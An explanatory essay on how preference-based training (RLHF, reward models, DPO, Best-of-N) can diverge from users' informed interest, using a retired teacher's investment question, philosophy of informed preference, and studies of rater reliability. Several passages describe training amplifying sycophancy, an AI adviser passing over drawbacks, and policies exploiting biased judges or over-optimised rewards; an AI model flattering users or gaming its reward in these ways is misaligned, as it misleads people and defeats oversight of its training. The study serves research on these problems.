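# Rater approval and the user's informed interest in preference-based training

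## How raters' choices become a model's behaviour

Preference-based training is a family of methods for shaping how an AI language model answers people. Raters, usually paid workers, compare the model's answers, and engineers then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters chose. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped turn raw text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT. The rater is usually not the user, who wrote the prompt and has a use for the answer. What raters approve of can therefore differ from what is in the user's informed interest, which is roughly what would serve the user's aims, as the user would judge if they knew the facts and the consequences.

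Suppose a retired teacher wants steady income from some savings and asks a chatbot about buying shares in a utility company. One answer is warm and upbeat, describing the company as a household name whose revenue grew last year and the shares as a fine first step. The other begins with the company's two dividend cuts in the past three years and adds that its debts make a third plausible. A rater with two minutes and no savings at stake could easily pick the first answer, even though the second would be better for the teacher, who needs the dividends.

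Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) observed something similar in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*. Their 31 participants played investors with written profiles and discussed four stocks with each of two AI advisers, one extroverted and one conscientious. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to pass over serious drawbacks. Participants were more willing to use it (5.46 against 4.89 on a seven-point scale), yet after talking to it they ranked the stocks less like a financial expert did (a correlation of 0.12, against 0.26 with the conscientious adviser). This is decent evidence that people can prefer an adviser that helps them less, but poor evidence about the size of the effect, because the study is small, the paper does not mark the gap in rankings as statistically significant, and participants judged whole conversations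 instead of single answers.

### From a choice to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) details the standard three-step method. Engineers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect raters' comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Then they train the first model, now called the policy, to write answers that score well. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, engineers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 for the last step.

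In the comparison step, the model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. Teams prefer to take the answers from a recent version of the model in training, because models have different habits and labels on another model's answers help less. Some interfaces also record how strong the rater's preference is. An early one at Anthropic used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, though the engineers still reduced the result to a binary choice before training. The resulting preference label records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Because the rater only compares the answers, the label looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong.

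Most reward models turn these records into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of answer A for the given prompt, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels.

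It is worth working out where that minimisation ends up. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 70 choose A. Write d for the score difference r(A) − r(B). The total loss is then

$$L(d) = -70 \ln \sigma(d) - 30 \ln \sigma(-d)$$

and its slope is 100σ(d) − 70. The slope reaches zero when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85. In other words, the best-fitting reward difference is the log-odds of the raters' choice. An even split would give 0 and a 90–10 split about 2.2. Real datasets rarely hold a hundred votes on one pair, so a reward model pools information across similar prompts and answers and its scores are a smoothed version of this. The target is the same, though.

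In the teacher's case, if 70 of 100 raters prefer the cheerful answer, a reward model that scores it 0.85 higher fits their choices perfectly. The loss contains only a prompt, two answers and a choice. It has no term for whether the company cut its dividend again in the spring. It also leaves out user context, the facts about the teacher's situation that determine which answer is better, except where the prompt mentions them.

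Collecting more labels does not fix this. With 100 comparisons, the 95% margin of error around 0.85 is about 0.43 either way, and with 10,000 it is about 0.04. But if people in the teacher's position, knowing how things turned out, would have split 70–30 for the careful answer, the score difference that tracked their interest would be −0.85, and the extra labels would only give a more precise estimate of a number with the wrong sign.

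How often raters prefer the answer that serves the user worse has to be measured, and expert raters should be a favourable case. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) gathered 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers from more than 700 clinicians, who also scored answers on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. On any single safety criterion, between 39% and 46% of the votes that could be analysed in full went to an answer that the same clinician had scored no higher than the rejected one. Most of these were ties, so something else had to settle the vote. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored worse on a given criterion only 2% to 4% of the time.

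Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, of 0.59 against 0.55). Doctors may have good reasons to want a clear and complete answer, so not all of this preference is superficial. Still, expert votes seem to carry a good deal of information about safety and at least as much about presentation, and a single score fitted to the votes combines the two. As the arithmetic above also shows, Elhassan and colleagues note that more votes can narrow the confidence intervals of a preference ranking without bringing it any closer to a ranking by safety.

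### From a score to a policy

With a reward model in hand, engineers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the policy π writes for a prompt x. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximise the score without a penalty tends to produce text that scores well for bad reasons. Lambert treats this over-optimisation as a persistent problem of the method.

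The ideal solution to this objective multiplies the probability that the starting model gives each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on this solution, but uses β for what is 1/β here, so a larger value means a stronger push towards high-scoring answers. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula makes it easy to see the effect of optimisation pressure, which is the strength of that push.

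Suppose the starting model gives the teacher the cheerful answer and the careful answer equally often, and the reward gap between them is 0.85, as before. At β = 1, the cheerful answer becomes 70/30 times as likely as the careful one, which matches the raters' split. At β = 0.5, that ratio is squared, and the policy chooses the cheerful answer over the careful one about 84% of the time. At β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, which makes it nearly 4,800 to one, so the policy almost never gives the careful answer even though 30% of raters preferred it.

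Training pressure can turn a moderate majority among raters into a nearly uniform habit in the model. This is welcome when the majority picked the answer that serves the user, but otherwise it compounds the raters' error. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training amplifies any trait that goes with high reward among the starting model's answers, including agreement with a user's mistakes. The KL penalty slows this down, but it measures distance from the starting model, and that distance has no particular connection to the user's interest.

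Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use the same reward model. The system draws N answers from the starting model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without retraining the model. A larger N increases the optimisation pressure. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are cheerful and always score higher than the careful ones. A careful answer is then returned only when all N draws are careful, which happens one time in 16 for N = 4 and one time in 65,536 for N = 16. Actual scores overlap more, so the real decline would be gentler. According to Lambert, related techniques are common in the expensive tiers of chat products, which use extra computing power on each query. Rejection sampling, a related method, also fine-tunes the model on the winning answers, typically with 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

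Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. The trick is to read the ideal solution backwards. If the best policy is the starting model reweighted by e^(r/β), then the reward of an answer must equal β ln(π/π_start) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference, leaving

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(A)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(B)}\right)$$

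Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy itself to the raters' labels. With a flexible enough model and plentiful data, it has the same target as a separate reward model, which is the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to another. In practice DPO and reinforcement learning produce somewhat different models, since DPO typically learns from a fixed set of pairs while reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has tended to do better, though it is much harder to run. The choice between them matters little for the gap between raters' approval and users' informed interest, because both methods fit the same record of which answers raters picked.

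### What human labels still do

In some training recipes, human comparisons no longer supply most of the training signal. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) divides current reinforcement learning for language models into three kinds: learning from human feedback, learning from verifiable rewards (a program checks the answer, as in mathematics or coding), and learning from rubrics (an AI judge scores the answer against a list of explicit criteria). Automatic checks are of limited use for the teacher's question because it has no answer key. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for such work.

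NVIDIA publishes its training recipes in unusual detail, and they give a fair idea of how verifiable rewards and RLHF are combined. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the primary training stage uses verifiable rewards, and RLHF follows to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The recipe in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keeps RLHF only for the larger of its two models. It also trains a specialist "teacher" model for alignment, which the final model then learns from.

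Even within RLHF, an AI grader trained on human judgements now often scores the model's answers in place of people. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained such a grader on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, together with votes by users of the public comparison site Arena and some synthetic safety data. The grader was rewarded for matching the recorded rankings and helpfulness scores, which the report treats as ground truth. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a grader of this kind that reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It does this without a person looking at the answers, using a standard of helpfulness learned largely from people's judgements of other answers.

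Outsiders can't easily tell how much the leading companies rely on fresh human labels. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and not very open about it. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Academic studies often find that the cheaper AI labels work about as well, yet frontier companies still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI-generated data is less noisy than human data but more biased. That is plausible if bias means departure from what people prefer. But human labels are also biased when measured against users' informed interest, and Lambert lists several of these biases, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the reader.

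Removing human raters does not eliminate sycophancy either. OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, went through a DPO stage that included 125,000 pairs of answers in which a large AI model wrote the "chosen" answer and a much smaller one wrote the "rejected" answer, so no human chose between them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user at the expense of accuracy) more than doubled after that stage.

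Graders that learn from human labels can take on the labels' faults. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats this as inevitable for any judge fine-tuned on human evaluations, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds that a policy trained against a biased judge may learn to exploit the bias instead of improving. A rubric could avoid this problem if somebody wrote "mentions the risk to the dividend" into it, but several recent methods derive the rubric from preference labels. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge to predict which answer was labelled as preferred. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) drafts five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, then refines or discards any that fail to reproduce the label. This check is a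 sensible guard against an AI model's own quirks, but on the teacher's question, with the majority's vote as the label, it would tend to throw out a rubric that gave the dividend its proper weight.

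## Deciding what a preference label should measure

A rater asked which of two answers is better must first decide what "better" means. In the teacher's case, the choice could measure at least five different things, which don't all favor the same answer.

| What the label records | The question behind it | Likely choice for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's liking | Which answer do I like more? | Cheerful |
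| The rater's guess at the user's liking | Which would the teacher like more? | Cheerful, unless the rater pictures someone cautious |
| The user's satisfaction | Which is the teacher happier with? | Cheerful, until the dividend falls |
| The user's informed preference | Which would the teacher choose, knowing the company's record and the risks? | Careful |
| The user's interest | Which is better for the teacher, whatever the teacher thinks? | Careful, or an answer that warns against relying on one company |

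Informed preference and interest usually agree, but they can differ. The teacher might know all about the company's debts and still want the shares because the teacher's late husband worked there for thirty years. An answer explaining how to buy them would match the teacher's informed preference, even if the shares are a poor way to secure an income.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a longer list of what an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour shows they want), informed preferences, interest or well-being, and values (what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it). Gabriel moves down the list by finding faults with the earlier options. An AI that follows instructions too literally can produce results the person didn't want, as when King Midas's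 food turned to gold. Intentions can rest on bad information. Behaviour can reveal preferences for harmful things, and people who have been deprived may learn to want less. Informed preferences avoid many of these errors by correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning, but a person can still knowingly choose self-harm. Serving people's objective interests would avoid that, but it leaves open what to do when those interests conflict.

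Gabriel mostly discusses one person directing one AI, so the list doesn't include the preferences of a stranger paid to judge the answer. A rater's choice may well be a revealed preference of the rater, but it is evidence about the user only if we also assume that the two want the same thing.

The mathematics of reward models does not determine which target to use. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function could encode any of Gabriel's targets, depending on how engineers learn it. If anyone had labels that recorded the informed preferences of retired teachers, engineers could fit the Bradley-Terry formula to them as easily as to labels that record what raters like.

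### Who judges, what they know and when

A rater's approval can differ from the user's informed interest because the rater is not the user, lacks relevant facts, or has not seen the answer's consequences. The example below uses invented percentages to show how these three gaps might add up for the teacher's two answers, and gives the score difference a reward model would learn from each percentage.

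| Who chooses | Share preferring the cheerful answer | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 70% | 0.85 |
| People in the teacher's position | 60% | 0.41 |
| The same people, after reading the company's accounts | 45% | −0.20 |
| The same people, a year later | 30% | −0.85 |

The change of judge accounts for 0.44 of the total gap of about 1.7, the extra facts for 0.61 and the year's wait for 0.65. Letting users choose for themselves closes only a quarter of the gap here, and the score still has the wrong sign. The breakdown depends on the order of the steps, since a rater who read the accounts might also change their mind.

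Time should be treated separately from knowledge because outcomes depend partly on luck. If the company narrowly survives and pays its dividend, a teacher pleased with the result may endorse the cheerful answer a year later, even though it was bad advice when it was given. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), allows for this by defining reasonable expectations as a set of likely futures with sensible probabilities, chosen on the best information available. By that standard, a rating made in hindsight is evidence about informed interest, but it can mislead.

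### The full-information account

The idea of an informed preference comes from a family of theories about what makes something good for a person. Harsanyi and the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton each defended a version. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reaches Railton's by repairing simpler ones, and the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. What is good for a person depends on that person's own desires.
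2. Actual desires can rest on mistakes. Harsanyi's example is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants drug B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment, when drug A is.
3. The desires that count are therefore the ones the person would have with full information, the ability to take it in, and sound reasoning about means and ends. Ron's informed preference is for A.
4. A fully informed person may want things that don't suit the actual one. A labourer who had learned advanced mathematics might long to prove theorems, but that has little bearing on what is good for the labourer now.
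5. The informed self should therefore say what they would want their actual self to want, in the actual self's circumstances.

Harsanyi and Brandt work with something like the third step, and Railton adds the last two. Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make things worse. "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

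The fifth step is important for judging answers. A fully informed teacher would already know about the dividend cuts and gain nothing from reading about them, but would want the real teacher to read about them. In this sense, the careful answer serves the teacher's informed interest.

Railton also holds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, and that Lonnie-Plus's advice merely reflects those facts. This helps anyone collecting labels, because a rater can't consult an ideal teacher but can check facts, such as those in a dividend record.

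### Could anyone be fully informed?

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in a 1995 article, doubted that the idea of full information is coherent. Knowing what a life is like seems to require living it, and living one life can prevent someone from experiencing another as the person living it would. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel recalls his example of the first kiss. After several kisses, an ideal adviser can no longer experience one as somebody who has never been kissed. Erasing the adviser's memory between lives only produces a series of verdicts that may contradict each other. Rosati's objection, as Norlin (1995) explains it in a review, is that someone able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of deliberate insensitivity would have to adapt so completely to each that no independent personality remained to prefer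 either.

One reply to these arguments is to require less knowledge. Norlin notes that they apply only to theories that require knowing everything about one's options, and suggests that Rosati might accept a theory that required knowing all one is capable of knowing. The essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, traces Sobel's argument to a premise that the ideal judge must never err, and rejects that premise. In 2009, Sobel himself still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available.

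The modest version is nearly always enough for preference labels. Choosing between the teacher's two answers requires some facts about one company and one household, but no knowledge of what other possible lives would be like. The difficulty returns when a user asks whether to have children or join a monastery. Equally well-informed versions of that user might disagree, in which case a tie would be a more accurate label than a preference for either answer.

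Another objection is that people may have no reason to follow the wishes of their idealized selves. Rosati's unsympathetic person may not care what a sympathetic adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would. She also argues that the account deals poorly with questions about what kind of person to become, because it ties people to what currently motivates them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997), answers that people's ideals for themselves are already part of what motivates them.

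Shemmer thinks the adviser needs a standard for turning its own desires into advice. He rules out benevolence because it means wanting the person's good, which the theory is supposed to define. He proposes that the adviser offer only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, perhaps through someone they have reason to trust. He concludes that the resulting theory still clashes with ordinary ideas of well-being.

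David Enoch, another critic, asked why a theory that grounds a person's good in desires should correct those desires. People check that a watch is working because the time doesn't depend on the watch. Correcting desires likewise seems to presuppose a good that doesn't depend on them. Sobel answers that a desire based on false beliefs about a thing is not really a desire for that thing as it is. That seems right for the teacher, who wants a steady income and has mistaken these shares for a source of it.

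Observers have more trouble telling what a person would value for its own sake. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. An observer can safely assume that health is good for Lonnie, but has no comparable way to tell whether music is good for David. Zhuang uses this to reject Railton's whole project, and that conclusion may be too strong. Still, raters can judge a user's means more reliably than the user's ends.

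### Whose standard, and who applies it

This approach can seem paternalistic, as if it allows experts to tell people what they really want. The objection is that a rater who chooses the careful answer over the one the teacher would enjoy replaces the teacher's judgement with their own.

The standard for a user's informed interest comes from the user's own aims. Harsanyi's test case is drug addiction. If an addict decides after careful reflection that life would be better without the drug, that is the addict's informed preference, even if the addict lacks the willpower to quit. If the addict reflects just as carefully and decides to continue, Harsanyi accepts that as an informed preference too. He also mentions that Freud refused strong painkillers during his last illness because he preferred pain to a clouded mind. A doctor working from a general list of human interests might well have prescribed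 them.

This answers the charge in principle, but a practical risk remains because someone other than the user has to apply the standard. Harsanyi excludes "spurious" preferences, such as those produced by compulsion or self-deception, and a rater could apply that label to any wish they find foolish. Shemmer's requirement suggests checking whether the rater could tell the user the reason for preferring an answer, and whether the user could reasonably accept it. "You need the income and this company keeps cutting its dividend" passes this check. Withholding instructions for buying the shares, in case the teacher uses them, probably fails it.

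Some critics object to basing alignment on preferences at all, even informed ones. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) goes further and rejects what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as what human values basically consist of, the basic evidence about those values or the basic standard for how an AI should act. It proposes standards suited to an AI's social role instead, such as that of a general-purpose assistant.

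Their criticism is persuasive against the view that alignment is only a matter of satisfying informed preferences. It is weaker against the narrower claim that informed preference is a good test of whether an answer served a particular user. But that test misses duties that come with a role. For example, an accountant shouldn't falsify a client's books even if a fully informed client would want it.

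### Four difficult requests

A smoker asks a chatbot to confirm that ten cigarettes a day isn't so bad. Reassurance would please the smoker and perhaps many raters. As with Harsanyi's addict, the informed preference depends on the person. If the smoker has tried to quit twice this year, reassurance undermines that aim. A smoker who has weighed the risks and decided to continue doesn't need a lecture, but false reassurance fails this person too, because they chose to accept the real risk. An objective standard of health would favor pushing both smokers towards quitting, but given their informed preferences, the chatbot should tell both the truth and offer only the first a plan for quitting.

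The danger of paternalism is greater when a student pastes in a calculus problem and asks for the answer. A rater who believes in education may choose a patient lesson over the bare answer because they think it serves the student's interest. A future engineer thinking ahead to the exam would probably agree, but a student who has already solved the problem and is checking the last line just wants the number. Under the definition, it is clear which response is better for each student, but their prompts could be identical, so the rater has no way to tell which student is asking.

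An informed person would not always choose to be given more information. Suppose a widower asks whether his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance sooner, and the medical answer is "possibly". Railton's adviser, who knows this and is not in distress, could still want the widower to hear first that he acted as most people would have, and to get the odds if he asks again. The rater and the user may both like this comforting answer, and the user's informed self may recommend it too. A flat falsehood, such as "nothing could have helped", is harder to judge. Some people would want to be told it and others would be appalled, so on the full-information account, whether to say it depends on the person. Anyone who thinks an AI should never tell such a falsehood needs a separate principle of honesty, which would belong with Gabriel's values.

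Finally, an amateur novelist may know that the draft is weak and that chatbots praise almost anything, yet still want praise to get through the next chapter. Many people who ask for praise want a reader's sincere admiration and would lose interest if they kept in mind that the words came from a chatbot. In Sobel's terms, they don't desire the praise as it is, whereas this novelist does. Harsanyi lets people's own informed preferences decide how much a pleasure based on error should count, and this novelist isn't even in error. So praise does serve the novelist's informed interest.

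The choice causes trouble when it becomes a training label. A reward model trained on the first novelist's choice will tend to score praise highly for another novelist who sends a very similar prompt, unless something in the prompt distinguishes the two. The second novelist may believe the whole reply and pay for a print run.

### Does the label record a preference?

Every definition so far assumes that the person choosing has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this assumption often fails, especially for questions about values. They draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

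Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from somebody with no view, who responds because the task demands it.
- A **constructed preference** is a view that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the order of the options.
- A **measurement artefact** comes from a fault in the process, such as a confusing task or a careless reading.
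- A **genuine preference** reflects the rater's real values or tastes, though it may still be loosely formed.

Very different opinions can produce the same votes. A 70–30 split in favor of a cheerful answer over a careful one could come from 40 raters who firmly prefer the cheerful answer and 60 who have no view and choose at random. It could also come from 30 raters who firmly prefer the careful answer and 70 who have no view and pick whichever answer appears first, if the cheerful answer is always shown first. The reward model learns a score difference of 0.85 in both cases, even though everyone with a view preferred the cheerful answer in the first case and the careful answer in the second.

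Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two real datasets in which the same person had rated similar material more than once. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of near-matching items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

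The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because four of its seven prompt pairs differed in meaning, which gave people good reason to rate them differently. In the three pairs with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

For PRISM, the researchers classified the 44 cases in which a rater had scored exactly the same exchange inconsistently. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced one time and evasive the next. The 57% classed as non-attitudes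 is a share of cases chosen for their inconsistency, not of all labels. The researchers also relied partly on content to classify the cases, treating dull exchanges as ones on which nobody would have a stable view.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were random, it should not shift ratings so clearly in one direction. Age, politics and other traits did little to explain which raters were inconsistent, so a lab could not easily screen them out in advance.

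The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent, and people who score most prompts near the top of the scale have less room to contradict themselves, which could produce part of the 13-point gap. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would improve. PluriHarms raters also judge the harm in a prompt instead of choosing between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

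The evidence is good enough to justify showing raters a few items twice, with the order or wording changed. This takes little extra work and would distinguish a stable 70–30 split from one that depends on which answer comes first. Repeating items would not reveal what the raters think they are measuring. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each can apply that reading with perfect consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for finding such differences, including interviews in which raters explain how they understood the question.

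## Choosing who labels: hired annotators or the person who asked

After a lab decides what its labels should measure, it still has to find people to provide them. Labs have used three main arrangements, which differ in who writes the prompt and whether the labeler has any use for the answer.

| Who judges | Whose prompt | Does the judge need the answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired contractors | A stranger's | No | InstructGPT |
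| Hired contractors | Their own | Sometimes | Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data |
| Unpaid volunteers | Their own | Often | Votes on the comparison site Arena |

### Contractors judging a stranger's prompt

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to judge answers for InstructGPT. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI's customers had written about four-fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model, and contractors had written the rest. The contractors had only the prompt to help them infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear. They marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, but they had no reason to mark a prompt they had confidently misread.

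OpenAI chose the contractors partly for how closely their rankings matched those of its own researchers. Only 19 of them answered a voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Of these, about three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). If the retired teacher had been an OpenAI customer, the person judging the answers would probably have been decades younger.

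Any two of the contractors who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. In a separate group, who had taken no screening test and whose labels OpenAI kept out of training, the figure was 77.3%. This second group also preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so the model had not simply learned the quirks of a few individuals. Both groups were outsiders to the prompts, though, and a rough calculation shows how little their agreement reveals about the customer. Treat every comparison as a choice between two answers, and suppose each contractor independently sides with the majority view with probability p. Two contractors agree when both side with it or both depart from it:

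$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.84$$

Now suppose the majority view is what the customer wanted on 80% of prompts. A single contractor then matches the customer 0.84 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 0.2 ≈ 70% of the time. A vote among a thousand contractors would match the customer 80% of the time, and adding more contractors would not improve that. The 80% is invented, and it can't be estimated from the agreement rate, because contractors who all misread a prompt in the same way agree perfectly.

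Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular set of paid contractors and to their own, since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers had some influence because they chose which prompts to send. But a customer is often a business, whose goals may differ from those of its users. It might, for example, want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. Many of the customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

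They also dropped an early question that asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer.

### Contractors judging their own prompts

Anthropic let the same person write the prompt and judge the answers. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues paid crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn the worker saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. Early on, about 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic selected workers for the sophistication and variety of their messages, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not filter them by how often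 their choices matched anyone else's.

Hired workers who rate replies to their own requests know what they meant, which removes some of the guesswork, but they do not always need the answer. A worker could ask about a real problem, but could equally invent a request for a week of cheap dinners and never cook any of them. That worker can tell whether the reply addresses the request, but will not find out that the third recipe takes two hours.

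Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of some 320 comparisons. This check was not designed to measure the gap between authors and outsiders. The researchers may have had different standards from the workers, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set.

### Volunteers judging their own prompts

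On Arena, visitors type a prompt, read two answers and vote for one. Unlike hired annotators, they aren't paid to make up prompts, so more of the prompts should come from people who want the answer, although some visitors surely come to test the models. Voters are also self-selected, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots may not resemble people who use one for help with a pension.

Ordinary users of a chat product are closer than hired annotators to the people a lab wants to serve, but they rarely leave labels. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found 65 explicit dislikes in a sample of about 40,000 conversations (0.16%) from a large Chinese assistant. They also point out that users normally see one answer at a time, so a vote between two answers may not match how people react in everyday use. Labs train on both votes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

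### How well outsiders recover the asker's view

If outsiders could reliably work out what the asker thought, it would hardly matter who did the labelling. The most direct comparison comes from a related problem, reading emotions in social media posts. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post, three who shared the author's age group, gender and race and three who differed on at least two of these.

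The researchers scored the outsiders with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the author's labels and penalises adding labels the author did not give. Annotators who resembled the author did slightly better (0.32) than those who did not (0.28). Five language models averaged 0.40, mainly because they found more of the authors' labels (50%, against 29% and 24% for the two human groups).

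Judging answers to prompts is probably easier than these scores suggest. Many of the 28 categories overlap, and some authors labelled posts they had written nearly a year earlier. People usually state what they want in a prompt, whereas they often only hint at a mood in a post. The study is stronger evidence that outsiders miss things than it is of how much they would miss in preference labelling.

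Web search is a closer match, because the searcher wants something and the result either provides it or doesn't. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) used labels that people gave to their own Bing search results, at or near the time they needed the results. The data contained about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results. The researchers then measured how accurately various outsiders reproduced the searchers' preferences, with typical crowdworkers as the baseline.

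| Who labels | Accuracy against typical crowd | Cost against typical crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowdworkers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees, mainly specialists in search metrics | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One-twentieth |

These relative gains rank the groups but don't show how far the best group's labels were from the searchers' own. GPT-4 also had an advantage because the researchers chose its instructions by testing which ones best reproduced searchers' labels. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that outside labelers vary widely in ability, and that training and oversight can recover a good part of what ordinary crowd workers miss.

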